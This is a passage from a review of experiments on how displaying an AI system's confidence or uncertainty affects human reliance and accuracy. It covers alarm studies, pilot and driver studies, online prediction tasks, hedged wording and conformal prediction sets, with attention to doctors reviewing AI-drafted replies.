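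The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the alarm had been right and wrong. In the experiments, they worked without the buzzer. They gained two points for each right decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and gained 1.5 for each correct order of chemicals.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, most students acted on nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 acted on some, and three acted on practically all. Because both kinds of mistake were equally bad, ignoring every alarm was the best policy when fewer than half were true. If 30% are true, a person who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while one who acts on a random 30% is right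 only 58% of the time. The cry-wolf effect was therefore a sensible response to alarms that nobody could check, and it also left more time for ordering chemicals.

In the second experiment, 80 students could check an image of the container that always showed whether it was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% true alarms, and nobody in the groups with 10% or 30% true alarms ignored nearly all the alarms. Those two groups made the right decision on 98% and 95% of alarms. The groups with 70% and 90% true alarms were right on 82% and 87%, because they more often acted without checking.

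Checking left students less time to place orders. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, they placed about 61 correct orders on average, compared with about 75 when they could not check. By the checking rule, many of the checks were not worthwhile. Students who could not check had completed an order about every ten seconds, so spending eight seconds on a check lost them roughly one point. Turning a wrong decision into a right one was worth four points. If only 10% of alarms were true, checking one instead of ignoring it gained 0.4 points on average, less than half of what the lost time was worth. If 50% were true, it gained two points and was well worth the time.

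The students also treated equal risks differently. When 90% of alarms were true, they mostly acted without checking and accepted a 10% chance of an unnecessary repair. When 10% were true, they almost always checked rather than accept a 10% chance of missing a fault. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may have thought a missed fault in a chemical plant was worse, regardless of how the experiment awarded points, or that acting on a false alarm seems more forgivable than ignoring a true one.

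A third experiment made checks slower by requiring 60 students to inspect two measurements, which took about 14 seconds. They checked only slightly less often.

Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace coolant in the plant's tanks. The group with 10% true alarms ignored most of them, and the group with 70% true alarms acted on most of them without checking. Manzey and colleagues consider this more rational in some respects than checking nearly everything. But the extra work also made students check fewer green lights. When 7% of green lights hid a fault, students with the extra task checked about 9% of the green lights, compared with about 40% in the second experiment. An overloaded reviewer might likewise stop looking at unflagged drafts.

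A graded alarm can reduce unnecessary checking. Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, in which people ordered chemicals better with a three-stage alarm than with a two-stage one. When participants could check the alarms, the two-stage group checked 92% of red lights. The three-stage group checked yellow lights just as often but only 37% of red ones, and made no more mistakes. But Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no benefit from grading when they made checking more demanding. Since checking a medical draft often takes longer than looking at a picture of a container, this result may be closer to what would happen in a hospital.

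### Pilots with an icing aid

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment on aids for pilots who run into ice. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the icing problem, and nine had a command display, which recommends an action. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with the command display. An AI-drafted reply is more like a command display, because it gives the doctor a finished answer instead of facts from which she could form her own.

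McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots a decision aid's confidence helped them use it better. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network-based aid that helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence.

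The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Ice on the tail can call for nearly the opposite response to ice on the wings, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the icing may make things worse by persisting.

Both groups knew the aid's overall reliability, so the benefit must have come from information about the particular situation. But pilots reversed a response partly because of low confidence and partly because they saw how the aircraft reacted to it.

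### Drivers who must take over

Drivers of partly automated cars can do other things until the automation fails, and then they have to take over quickly. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol that showed when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had more time left before they would have hit something. They were also more aware that the automation could fail, yet they gave it higher trust ratings, which suggests that showing uncertainty need not make people reject a system.

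*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes Beller's symbol as a simplified uncertain face on the dashboard. It also reports a 59-driver experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013), in which a display showed the car's uncertainty on a scale of seven bars. Drivers with the display spent more time looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without it, but they took over faster when they had to. This is close to calibrated reliance, since the display let them relax when the automation was reliable and prepared them for when it wasn't.

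Kunze and colleagues tested 34 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to about 90. Part of the experiment compared drivers with and without a display showing a beating heart beside a number that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. All the drivers also searched for shapes on a tablet. After about 20 minutes, in thick fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle and signalled the driver to take over with seven seconds left before a collision.

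Drivers with the display had an average minimum time to collision of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for those without it. They also swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the traffic when they took over. These drivers had answered more questions about their surroundings correctly when the experimenters stopped the simulation earlier to test them.

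The drivers without the display could see the fog too, but neither their trust ratings nor how they divided their attention changed as it thickened. Drivers with the display trusted the car less in thick fog and moved about 22 percentage points of their viewing time away from the tablet. It seems that people can see why a machine might fail without connecting this to how much they should rely on it, and that a display can help them make the connection.

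The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort and completed fewer searches on the tablet, even in clear air, when it showed the least uncertainty. They spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover and disliked having to watch it for changes. A fixed score beside an AI draft should not need such constant attention, but the reviewer would still have to read it and decide how to respond.

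Kunze and colleagues' display was also accurate when drivers had to take over. The car asked for help when the displayed heart rate was at its highest, so the experiment can't show how drivers would have coped with a failure in clear air, when the rate would have been low. Trusting that low rate might have made their takeover worse.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon synthesized experiments on imperfect aids. Wickens and Colcombe cite this synthesis for the finding that people may do better to ignore an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, but often continue to depend on it. They also cite it for the finding that alarms help most when people have several tasks at once. The people who would benefit most from a reliable aid therefore also have the least time to find out whether theirs is reliable.

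The threshold corresponds to a d′ of 1.35. An alarm that catches 75% of faults and goes off in 25% of fault-free cases has this d′. If the confidence scores on AI drafts follow normal distributions, a d′ of 1.35 corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.83. The clinic's display, which showed either 70% or 95%, had a discrimination of 0.72.

That display still saved the reviewer time. The alarm in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues was also weaker than the threshold, with a d′ of 1.09. Students who could check it still got up to 98% of their decisions about alarms right. The 75% figure is therefore most useful as a warning about aids that people follow without checking.

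### What a reviewer of AI text lacks

Pilots and drivers can often see or feel a reason for a machine's uncertainty. A driver who sees the displayed heart rate rise also sees the fog, so she has some evidence that the display is right and some idea of what could go wrong. But a draft with a mistaken six-hour fasting time for a cataract patient looks no different from one with the correct two hours. If the draft's score is low, the surgeon may not know whether to doubt the fasting time, the eye drops or the date of the next appointment.

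The students in the chemical plant responded differently to red and yellow lights even though they could not see what made an alarm go off. They could do this because they had practised with feedback and knew how often each signal was right. Few reviewers of AI text get such practice.

Consequences also appear quickly in a simulator. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice feels the aircraft handle badly and can try something else, and a driver who takes over late sees the stopped vehicle ahead. A doctor who sends a wrong reply may hear about it weeks later, or never, so she has little chance to correct it or to learn that she should have taken the low score more seriously.

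Reviewers may have as much expertise as the people in the simulators, but those people had often practiced with the particular machine. An eye surgeon knows as much about cataracts as an instructor pilot knows about flying, and the Berlin experiments used students. Kunze and colleagues' drivers spent 30 to 40 minutes in practice scenarios that included emergencies, and Manzey and colleagues' students judged 100 containers before the experiment began. A hospital could do something similar by having doctors review old drafts with known errors and then showing them how often the drafts at each level of confidence had been right.

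Such practice would not give the doctor anything comparable to fog or a container image to check. A link to the hospital's fasting protocol would come closest, but it would let the doctor check only one statement, and a draft may contain a dozen.

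## Experiments on showing confidence beside AI predictions

Online experiments can test confidence scores on far more people than a simulator can. In a typical experiment, each participant reads about a case, sees an AI's prediction and gives a final answer, and some participants also see how confident the AI is. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the score. Comparing people who see the score with unaided people mostly measures how useful the prediction is, while comparing them with the AI working alone shows whether the person contributes anything.

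### Two early experiments

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own guess, saw information from an AI and then chose between their answer and the AI's. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

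Showing the AI's confidence scores changed when people followed the AI. Participants who did not see the scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw them switched significantly more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared in groups that had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers. Zhang and colleagues had expected participants to improve on the AI when its confidence was low, but the participants did not.

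In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by contrast, people with an AI did better than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people per group judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer law-school admission questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people without help. People who saw the prediction and confidence also did better than both the AI and unaided people on the other two tasks.

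However, everyone who saw the AI's prediction also saw its confidence, because the experiment tested whether explanations added anything to the two together. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have done just as well with the prediction alone. The confidence scores were still informative, since seven of the eight reviews the AI misjudged in each set of 50 were among the 25 with the lowest confidence.

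### Overlapping errors

Zhang and colleagues think showing confidence scores failed to improve accuracy because people and the AI found the same cases difficult. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants were right 65% of the time before they saw its information. The AI's lead was smaller when its confidence was low, but it was more accurate than participants in every confidence band. When there are only two possible answers, the more accurate of the two must be right in more than half of their disagreements. A participant with only the score to go on would therefore have done best to follow the AI every time, however low its confidence.

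When the AI's confidence was high, people followed it more if they saw the scores, but they seldom disagreed with it in those cases. Suppose a participant disagreed with the AI on four of the 16 cases with confidence above 80%, and the AI was right in 80% of such disagreements. If seeing the scores made her 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, she would switch 1.2 more times and gain about 0.7 correct answers out of 40, which is less than two percentage points. With only 36 people seeing scores and 36 not seeing them, the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small.

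Zhang and colleagues also tried to give people an advantage over the AI. They trained a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told some participants that they had information the model lacked. This made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI or to how accurate they were overall. The second model was right on 83% of ordinary test cases, compared with 84% for the full model, so the other seven facts must have supplied most of the same information. Having a fact that the model lacks helps a person only if that fact can't be inferred from the model's other inputs.

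The results of Bansal and colleagues fit this explanation. Among the beer reviews and law-school questions were many cases that people found hard and the AI got right. Few of the book reviews were like this, and people with the AI were only 2.2% more accurate on them than people without it, compared with 20.1% on the law-school questions. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

### A larger test of uncertainty information

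*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison that Bansal and colleagues had left out, with many more participants than Zhang and colleagues had. Its first experiment had 445 participants in nine groups of about 50. Each participant made 40 decisions of one kind: whether a person had a high income, whether a borrower was a good credit risk or whether a student would pass a course. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of how certain the AI was. After each decision, all participants learned whether they were right.

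People who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than people without help, and people who also saw the AI's uncertainty were more accurate still. The second difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Because the three groups were almost equal in size, the test statistics imply that adding the uncertainty raised accuracy about a quarter as much as adding the prediction did. Seeing the uncertainty did not significantly change how long people took. Participants also rated their confidence in their answers from one to five, and these ratings matched their accuracy most closely among those who had seen the AI's uncertainty.

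Only two of the 150 participants who saw the AI's prediction alone did better than the AI, compared with seven of the 148 who also saw the prediction's uncertainty. The experiment was not designed to test this difference, and nine people are too few to support a conclusion about it. Marusich and colleagues suggest that beating the AI was rare because people and the AI had the same information.

This also makes the gain in accuracy harder to interpret. Of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty, 141 scored no higher than the AI, so they would have done at least as well by copying it. A display that only led people to follow the AI more often would have improved their accuracy, even if they became no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

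It is also unclear how accurate the displayed probabilities were. Marusich and colleagues ran the AI on 100 slightly altered copies of each case to see how much its probabilities varied. They then compared the probabilities with the true answers, which nobody could do for new cases in a working system. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an AI gives a student a 90% chance of passing, the Brier score is 0.01 if she passes and 0.81 if she fails.

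When there are two possible outcomes, any AI's right predictions have lower Brier scores than its wrong ones. The score is below 0.25 when the AI gives the true outcome a probability above 50%, which makes its prediction right, and above 0.25 when it gives less than 50%, which makes its prediction wrong. Marusich and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of their AI's quality, but an AI that claimed 99% confidence in everything would show it too. Participants may therefore have seen fairly ordinary scores, which would make the result more relevant to real systems.

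In the second experiment, 600 people did the same three tasks, all with the AI's uncertainty displayed. Half saw a single probability and half saw the distribution of probabilities across the altered copies. Within each half, some people saw a needle on a dial and others saw a dot plot. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that distributions would help more than single probabilities, and that dot plots would show a distribution better than needles. Neither choice made a significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.60 and p = 0.69) or response times. Each comparison had 300 people on each side, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected any large effect, but needles and dot plots are only two of the many ways to show uncertainty.

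The second experiment had no group that saw only the prediction, so it did not repeat the test that the first experiment had only narrowly passed.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared showing an AI's probabilities with other kinds of help. In the main puzzle experiment, participants chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Twenty students worked without help. Four other groups of 20 saw an AI's answer, either alone or with one of three additions: a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option. The researchers selected ten hard puzzles for each group so that the AI was right on exactly six.

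Unaided students solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. All four did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. The students who saw probabilities solved the most, 60.5%, which was almost exactly what they would have got by copying the AI.

Cohen and colleagues also measured how often students recovered from a wrong prediction by rejecting it and finding the right answer themselves. Students did so 37.5% of the time with probabilities and 16.2% of the time with written explanations, but a test across the four groups gave a p-value of 0.055, so the difference is only descriptive. Neither this p-value nor the 0.049 in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues is strong evidence, although they fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

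The recovery rates also don't measure how students treated correct predictions. Each group had 80 chances to recover from an error, and the percentages work out to 30 recoveries with probabilities and 13 with explanations. Students with probabilities agreed with 91 of the AI's 120 correct answers, compared with 101 for those with explanations, though this difference was not significant either. Overall, the probabilities group gave seven more correct answers out of 200. Some of its advantage in recovering from errors may have come from being more suspicious of the AI in general.

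The two groups also saw predictions from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, produced the answers with written explanations, and a neural network trained on this type of puzzle produced the answers with probabilities. The researchers selected the puzzles separately for each AI, so the network's errors may have been on puzzles that people found easier.

Even so, the students did not fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened under a simple rule that kept the AI's answer if its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Under this rule, 69.5% of the puzzles would have been answered correctly, nine percentage points more than the students managed. The gain would have come entirely from cases where the AI was right, because the rule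 would have reduced the number of right predictions that students rejected from 29 to six. Where the AI was wrong, the rule would have done slightly worse than the students, with 25 correct answers instead of 30, because it sometimes replaced a student's right answer with the AI's wrong one. The researchers fixed the ten-point threshold before they looked at the students' results, but they did not test the rule on a new group.

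People may make poor use of a score partly because they also consider their own confidence. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer similar puzzles before and after seeing the AI's prediction, which was shown without probabilities. When a student's first answer differed from the AI's, she switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if her confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% of the time if it was at the highest. People therefore have some idea of when they need help, even without a score. If the AI tends to be unsure about the same cases as they are, its score will be low just when they have no better answer.

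The results were quite different for law-school questions. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw probabilities got 47.0%. Accuracy was 55.5% with explanations written by human experts and 72.5% with explanations by ChatGPT-5. The ChatGPT-5 group did significantly better than each of the others and was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%. Its members agreed with more of the AI's right predictions and also answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong, so their higher accuracy did not come just from trusting the AI more or less.

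The probabilities in the two experiments differed in quality, so the reversal does not show that probabilities suit pictures and explanations suit text, although Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments may be easier to use on verbal problems. The puzzle network spread its probabilities over several options when it was uncertain. The researchers got ChatGPT-5's probabilities by asking it to state its confidence in each option, and it often gave very high figures to wrong answers. Its explanations covered every answer option in a sentence or two, so students could compare the arguments with the question. The explanations may have served more as a verification aid than as an argument for the AI's own choice.

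### The meta-analysis

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales. On average, human-AI combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

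How well people did with an AI did not differ significantly, on either of two measures, between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that did not. Human-AI pairs scored 0.12 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone when confidence was displayed and 0.29 below when it was not, which slightly favours displaying it. But pairs outperformed unaided people by 0.59 standard deviations with confidence displayed and by 0.66 without it, which slightly favours leaving it out.

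The pair's results did depend on whether people or the AI performed better alone. On average, the pair outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

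Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. A person who is more accurate than the AI can do better than either alone by keeping most of her own answers and accepting a little good advice. If she is much less accurate, she has to give up most of her answers just to match the AI, so a confidence score would have to change her behaviour far more for the pair to do better than either alone.

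The evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues does not support their conclusion that researchers may wish to put less effort into studying displayed confidence. They compared experiments that differed in many other ways, and they analyzed each possible influence separately. If researchers tend to display confidence on tasks where people perform poorly, for instance, this could hide a benefit. The results also varied so widely that a small benefit, like the one Marusich and colleagues found, would be hard to detect. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest that other features of an experiment may matter too, based on tentative evidence of better results in studies where participants received feedback.

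### What the experiments could have missed

The single experiments disagree less than they first appear to, because they made different comparisons.

| Experiment | People per group | Effect of adding the score to the prediction | Person with score compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, incomes | 9 | No significant change in accuracy | No improvement found |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews and law-school questions | About 100 | Not tested | Better on all three tasks |
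| Marusich and colleagues, first experiment | About 50 | Small gain (p = 0.049) | 7 of 148 people did better |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | 20 | No significant change in accuracy | 60.5% compared with 60% |
| Cohen and colleagues, law-school questions | 20 | 47.0% with it, 48.5% without | 47.0% compared with 60% |

Showing a confidence score can probably improve decisions a little, but none of these experiments shows that the score caused a person and an AI together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The experiment in which pairs most clearly outperformed the AI alone did not isolate the effect of the score. Adding a score produced a significant gain in only one experiment, where hardly any participants outperformed the AI.

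Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment could have missed a real effect because its groups were small. By a rough calculation, two groups of 20 people answering ten puzzles each would differ by five percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance alone, so the experiment could not have reliably detected a benefit of that size. A benefit of five percentage points might still be well worth having for a hospital that reviews thousands of drafts a week.

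The choice of cases, by contrast, may make confidence scores look more useful than they would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues sampled evenly from every band of confidence, which reduced their AI's accuracy from 84% to 75%. Cohen and colleagues selected questions so that the AI was wrong on 40% of them. A reviewer whose AI is wrong on 5% of drafts sees fewer errors, so even a very good score has fewer chances to improve her decisions.

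Score quality also varied between experiments. Zhang and colleagues checked that their AI's probabilities matched how often it was right, and Bansal and colleagues corrected their review-reading AI's scores for poor calibration. Cohen and colleagues did not correct theirs. The meta-analysis recorded only whether an experiment displayed confidence, so it grouped informative scores with poor ones that can mislead people into worse decisions. A fairer test would give the same people the same predictions with scores of known and varying quality.

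Perhaps most importantly for reviewers, the participants had no way to check an answer. A low confidence score could prompt them to think again, but they had only the facts already on the screen and their own judgement, which was often worse than the AI's. In the checking rule, this means d was low, so even knowing exactly where the errors were would have helped them little. A low score may be much more useful to a surgeon who can look up the hospital's protocol than it was to someone guessing a stranger's income.

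## Experiments comparing numbers, words, charts and answer sets

An interface can show the same uncertainty as a percentage, a sentence, a chart or a list of possible answers. If people misuse confidence scores because the scores are hard to interpret, a different format might help without any change to the AI.

### Percentages and frequencies

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked people without medical training to screen photographs for skin cancer with an AI's help. A prediction that a mole was benign could appear in four ways:

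- No uncertainty: only the prediction.
- Raw probability: "AI Confidence: 82", taken directly from a neural network that tended to be overconfident.
- Calibrated probability: "AI Confidence: 72", after a statistical correction.
- Calibrated frequency: a statement that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, "and 51 out of the 72 would actually be benign".

Fifty people judged 15 images each, answering once before and once after seeing the AI's prediction. They did not learn whether they were right. Their first answers were right 53% of the time and their final answers 67%. The AI was right on 80% of the images.

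When people disagreed with the AI, only those who saw the frequency statement switched more often when the AI was more confident. The two percentages had no detectable effect on when people switched. The frequency statement also seemed to make people less sure of mistakes they shared with the AI. When the AI agreed with a wrong answer, people's confidence rose by an average of 13 points out of 100 if they saw no uncertainty, but fell by 2.5 points if they saw the frequency statement.

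However, no format reduced over-reliance. People who had first given the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one in 12 of 21 cases with the frequency statement and in 8 of 18 cases with no uncertainty shown. This was partly because a high score on a wrong answer gives people no warning, whatever the format. The AI made only three errors, and its raw confidence in two of them was 94% and 82%, compared with an average of 88% across all the images.

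The frequency statement also differed from the percentages in more than format, because Cao and colleagues in effect multiplied by the confidence twice, turning 72% into 51 out of 100. If confidence fell from 90% to 60%, the last number in the statement would fall from 81 to 36, so people may have responded to the larger drop rather than the frequency format. A simpler statement, such as "72 out of 100 predictions like this are right", would have been a fairer test. The study also had only about 13 people per format. Its comparison of raw and calibrated percentages was weak because calibration changed the displayed number by only eight percentage points on average.

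### Question marks and violin plots

Ordered categories are less precise than percentages but may be easier to act on. In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict the percentile ranks of graduate school applicants. Participants saw a statistical model's prediction, such as the 81st percentile, alone, with a row of symbols in which more gold question marks meant more uncertainty, or with a violin plot. A violin plot is a shape drawn along the scale that is widest at the most likely values and longer when the model is less certain.

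Participants first saw ten predictions with the true results, which let them learn how uncertainty related to error. They then judged six applicants in every format and chose each time between the model's prediction and their own. Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment with 50 people, then repeated it with 27 others and six different applicants.

| Model's uncertainty | Participants | Adopted prediction shown alone | With violin plot | With question marks |
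|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First 50 | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low | Other 27 | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High | First 50 | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High | Other 27 | 38% | 44% | 30% |

In both groups, showing uncertainty in either format made people adopt the more certain predictions more often. It did not significantly reduce how often they adopted the uncertain ones or improve the accuracy of their final predictions.

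Zhao and colleagues conclude that question marks guide reliance better than violin plots, but their evidence is inconsistent. With question marks, the first group adopted predictions the model was certain about significantly more often than with violin plots, and the second group rejected uncertain predictions significantly more often. Neither difference was significant in the other group. Participants also rated the model as more reliable when they saw violin plots, although their choices did not follow its uncertainty more closely. A hospital that asked its doctors which display they trusted more might therefore choose the less useful one.

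### Quantile dot plots

A quantile dot plot shows a range of possible values as dots that people can count. The plots in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) have 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance. For example, an AI might predict that an operation will take about 20 minutes, with three of the dots beyond 30 minutes. A scheduler can count those dots and see a 15% chance that the operation will take longer than 30 minutes, without estimating the area under a curve.

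People seem to read probabilities well from dot plots. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review of ways to communicate uncertainty, cites a study in which people estimated probabilities more accurately from dot plots than from density plots, which show the same information as a smooth curve. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several evaluations in which dot plots supported statistical judgements better than intervals did. But people may need an explanation of dot plots first. In the pilot studies for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants unfamiliar with dot plots found them fuzzier than density plots, while those who received an explanation found them more concrete.

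People can read a probability correctly and still make a poor decision. The same review reports that the best charts for judging the size of an effect may not be the best for deciding what to do about it. Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between dot plots and needles on a dial. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites more encouraging work by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which dot plots made people slow down and think more analytically as they estimated house prices.

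Dot plots are also of limited use for reviewing text. They suit predicted quantities, such as the length of an operation, but most statements in a draft are either right or wrong. A designer could colour some of 20 dots to show the chance of error, but each dot would represent 5%, which is too coarse for the clinic that should check any draft with more than a 6.25% chance of error.

### Words

Kim and colleagues' experiment tested doubt expressed in words. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory, and let everyone search the internet. One group had no AI, a second saw answers from an AI search engine, and two more saw the same answers with a hedge on half of them. One of these last two groups saw first-person hedges, and the other saw impersonal ones. For example, an answer that had begun with a plain "No" might instead begin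 "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or "It's not clear, but it seems like".

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, mainly because the researchers chose questions so that the AI got half of them wrong.

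The hedges were equally common on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers to doubt. They could help only by making people think again or look for evidence. People's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong shows whether they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more suspicious. In the table, d′ measures how well people told them apart, and a lower criterion means people were readier to reject answers. Both are calculated from Kim and colleagues' figures.

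| Answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| First-person group, without hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, with hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, without hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, with hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

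Within the first-person group, a hedge made people more cautious about the answer containing it but hardly changed their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′). Impersonal hedges also made people more cautious, but d′ fell.

Caution alone can't explain the first-person group's higher accuracy, though. With a d′ of 0.76, the group that saw no hedges could have gained at most about four percentage points by becoming more suspicious. The first-person group did more than eight points better, going by the figures in the table, and it did better even on answers without a hedge. Perhaps seeing some hedges led people to check the AI's answers more often in general. People in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, while those who saw no hedges searched for 19%. The difference between hedged and unhedged answers was statistically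 significant, but the overall difference between the groups was not. The analysis that separated right answers from wrong ones was also exploratory, so the improvement in d′ needs another test.

Random hedges would probably do harm if the AI were usually right. Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If an AI were right 95% of the time, hedging 100 of its answers at random would lose about 2.9 correct decisions and gain 0.4. For hedging to help overall, wrong answers would have to be hedged at a much higher rate than right ones.

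The experiment also does not establish that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording, because the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. First-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system than impersonal hedges did (2.91 versus 3.36 out of 5).

### Chance and gaps in knowledge

An AI may be uncertain because the outcome depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has seen too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). The difference should matter to a reviewer because a surgeon can look up a fasting rule that the AI never learned, but not exactly how quickly a patient will recover. In the checking rule, d is high for errors like the missing fasting rule and low for errors in predicting recovery time.

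*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reason for an AI's uncertainty affects how people respond to it. In the first experiment, 80 people estimated house prices, saw an AI's estimate as a range, such as $97,000 to $103,000, and could then revise their own. The researchers told half of them that the range reflected chance and the other half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone had passed a test on what their kind of uncertainty meant. People moved less towards the AI's estimate when the range was wider, but the reason for the uncertainty made no significant difference.

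In the second experiment, 80 other people saw similar ranges, and half of them also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". On average, people moved 88% of the way towards the AI's estimate when both ratings were very low and 18% when both were very high. The two kinds had similar effects at each level. Showing the separate ratings did not significantly change average reliance, but people who saw them were more likely than the others to reject the AI's estimate completely when uncertainty due to chance was high.

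These participants had little reason to treat the two kinds differently. They knew four facts about each house, such as the number of bedrooms, and could not look up more, so learning that the AI lacked knowledge did not help them supply it. Holstein and colleagues also measured how far people relied on the AI, not whether their estimates improved. A fairer test for reviewers would let people check answers and record whether they spent more time on errors that checking could fix.

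### How conformal prediction builds an answer set

An answer set for a photograph of skin might contain only "mole", or both "mole" and "melanoma". Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which answers to include at a chosen error rate.

Suppose a clinic wants its sets to contain the correct diagnosis at least 80% of the time, and it has nine old photographs with known diagnoses. The basic method described by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, has three steps:

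1. For each old photograph, subtract the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. Suppose the nine resulting scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Add one to the number of photographs, multiply by 80% and round up if necessary. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, becomes the threshold.
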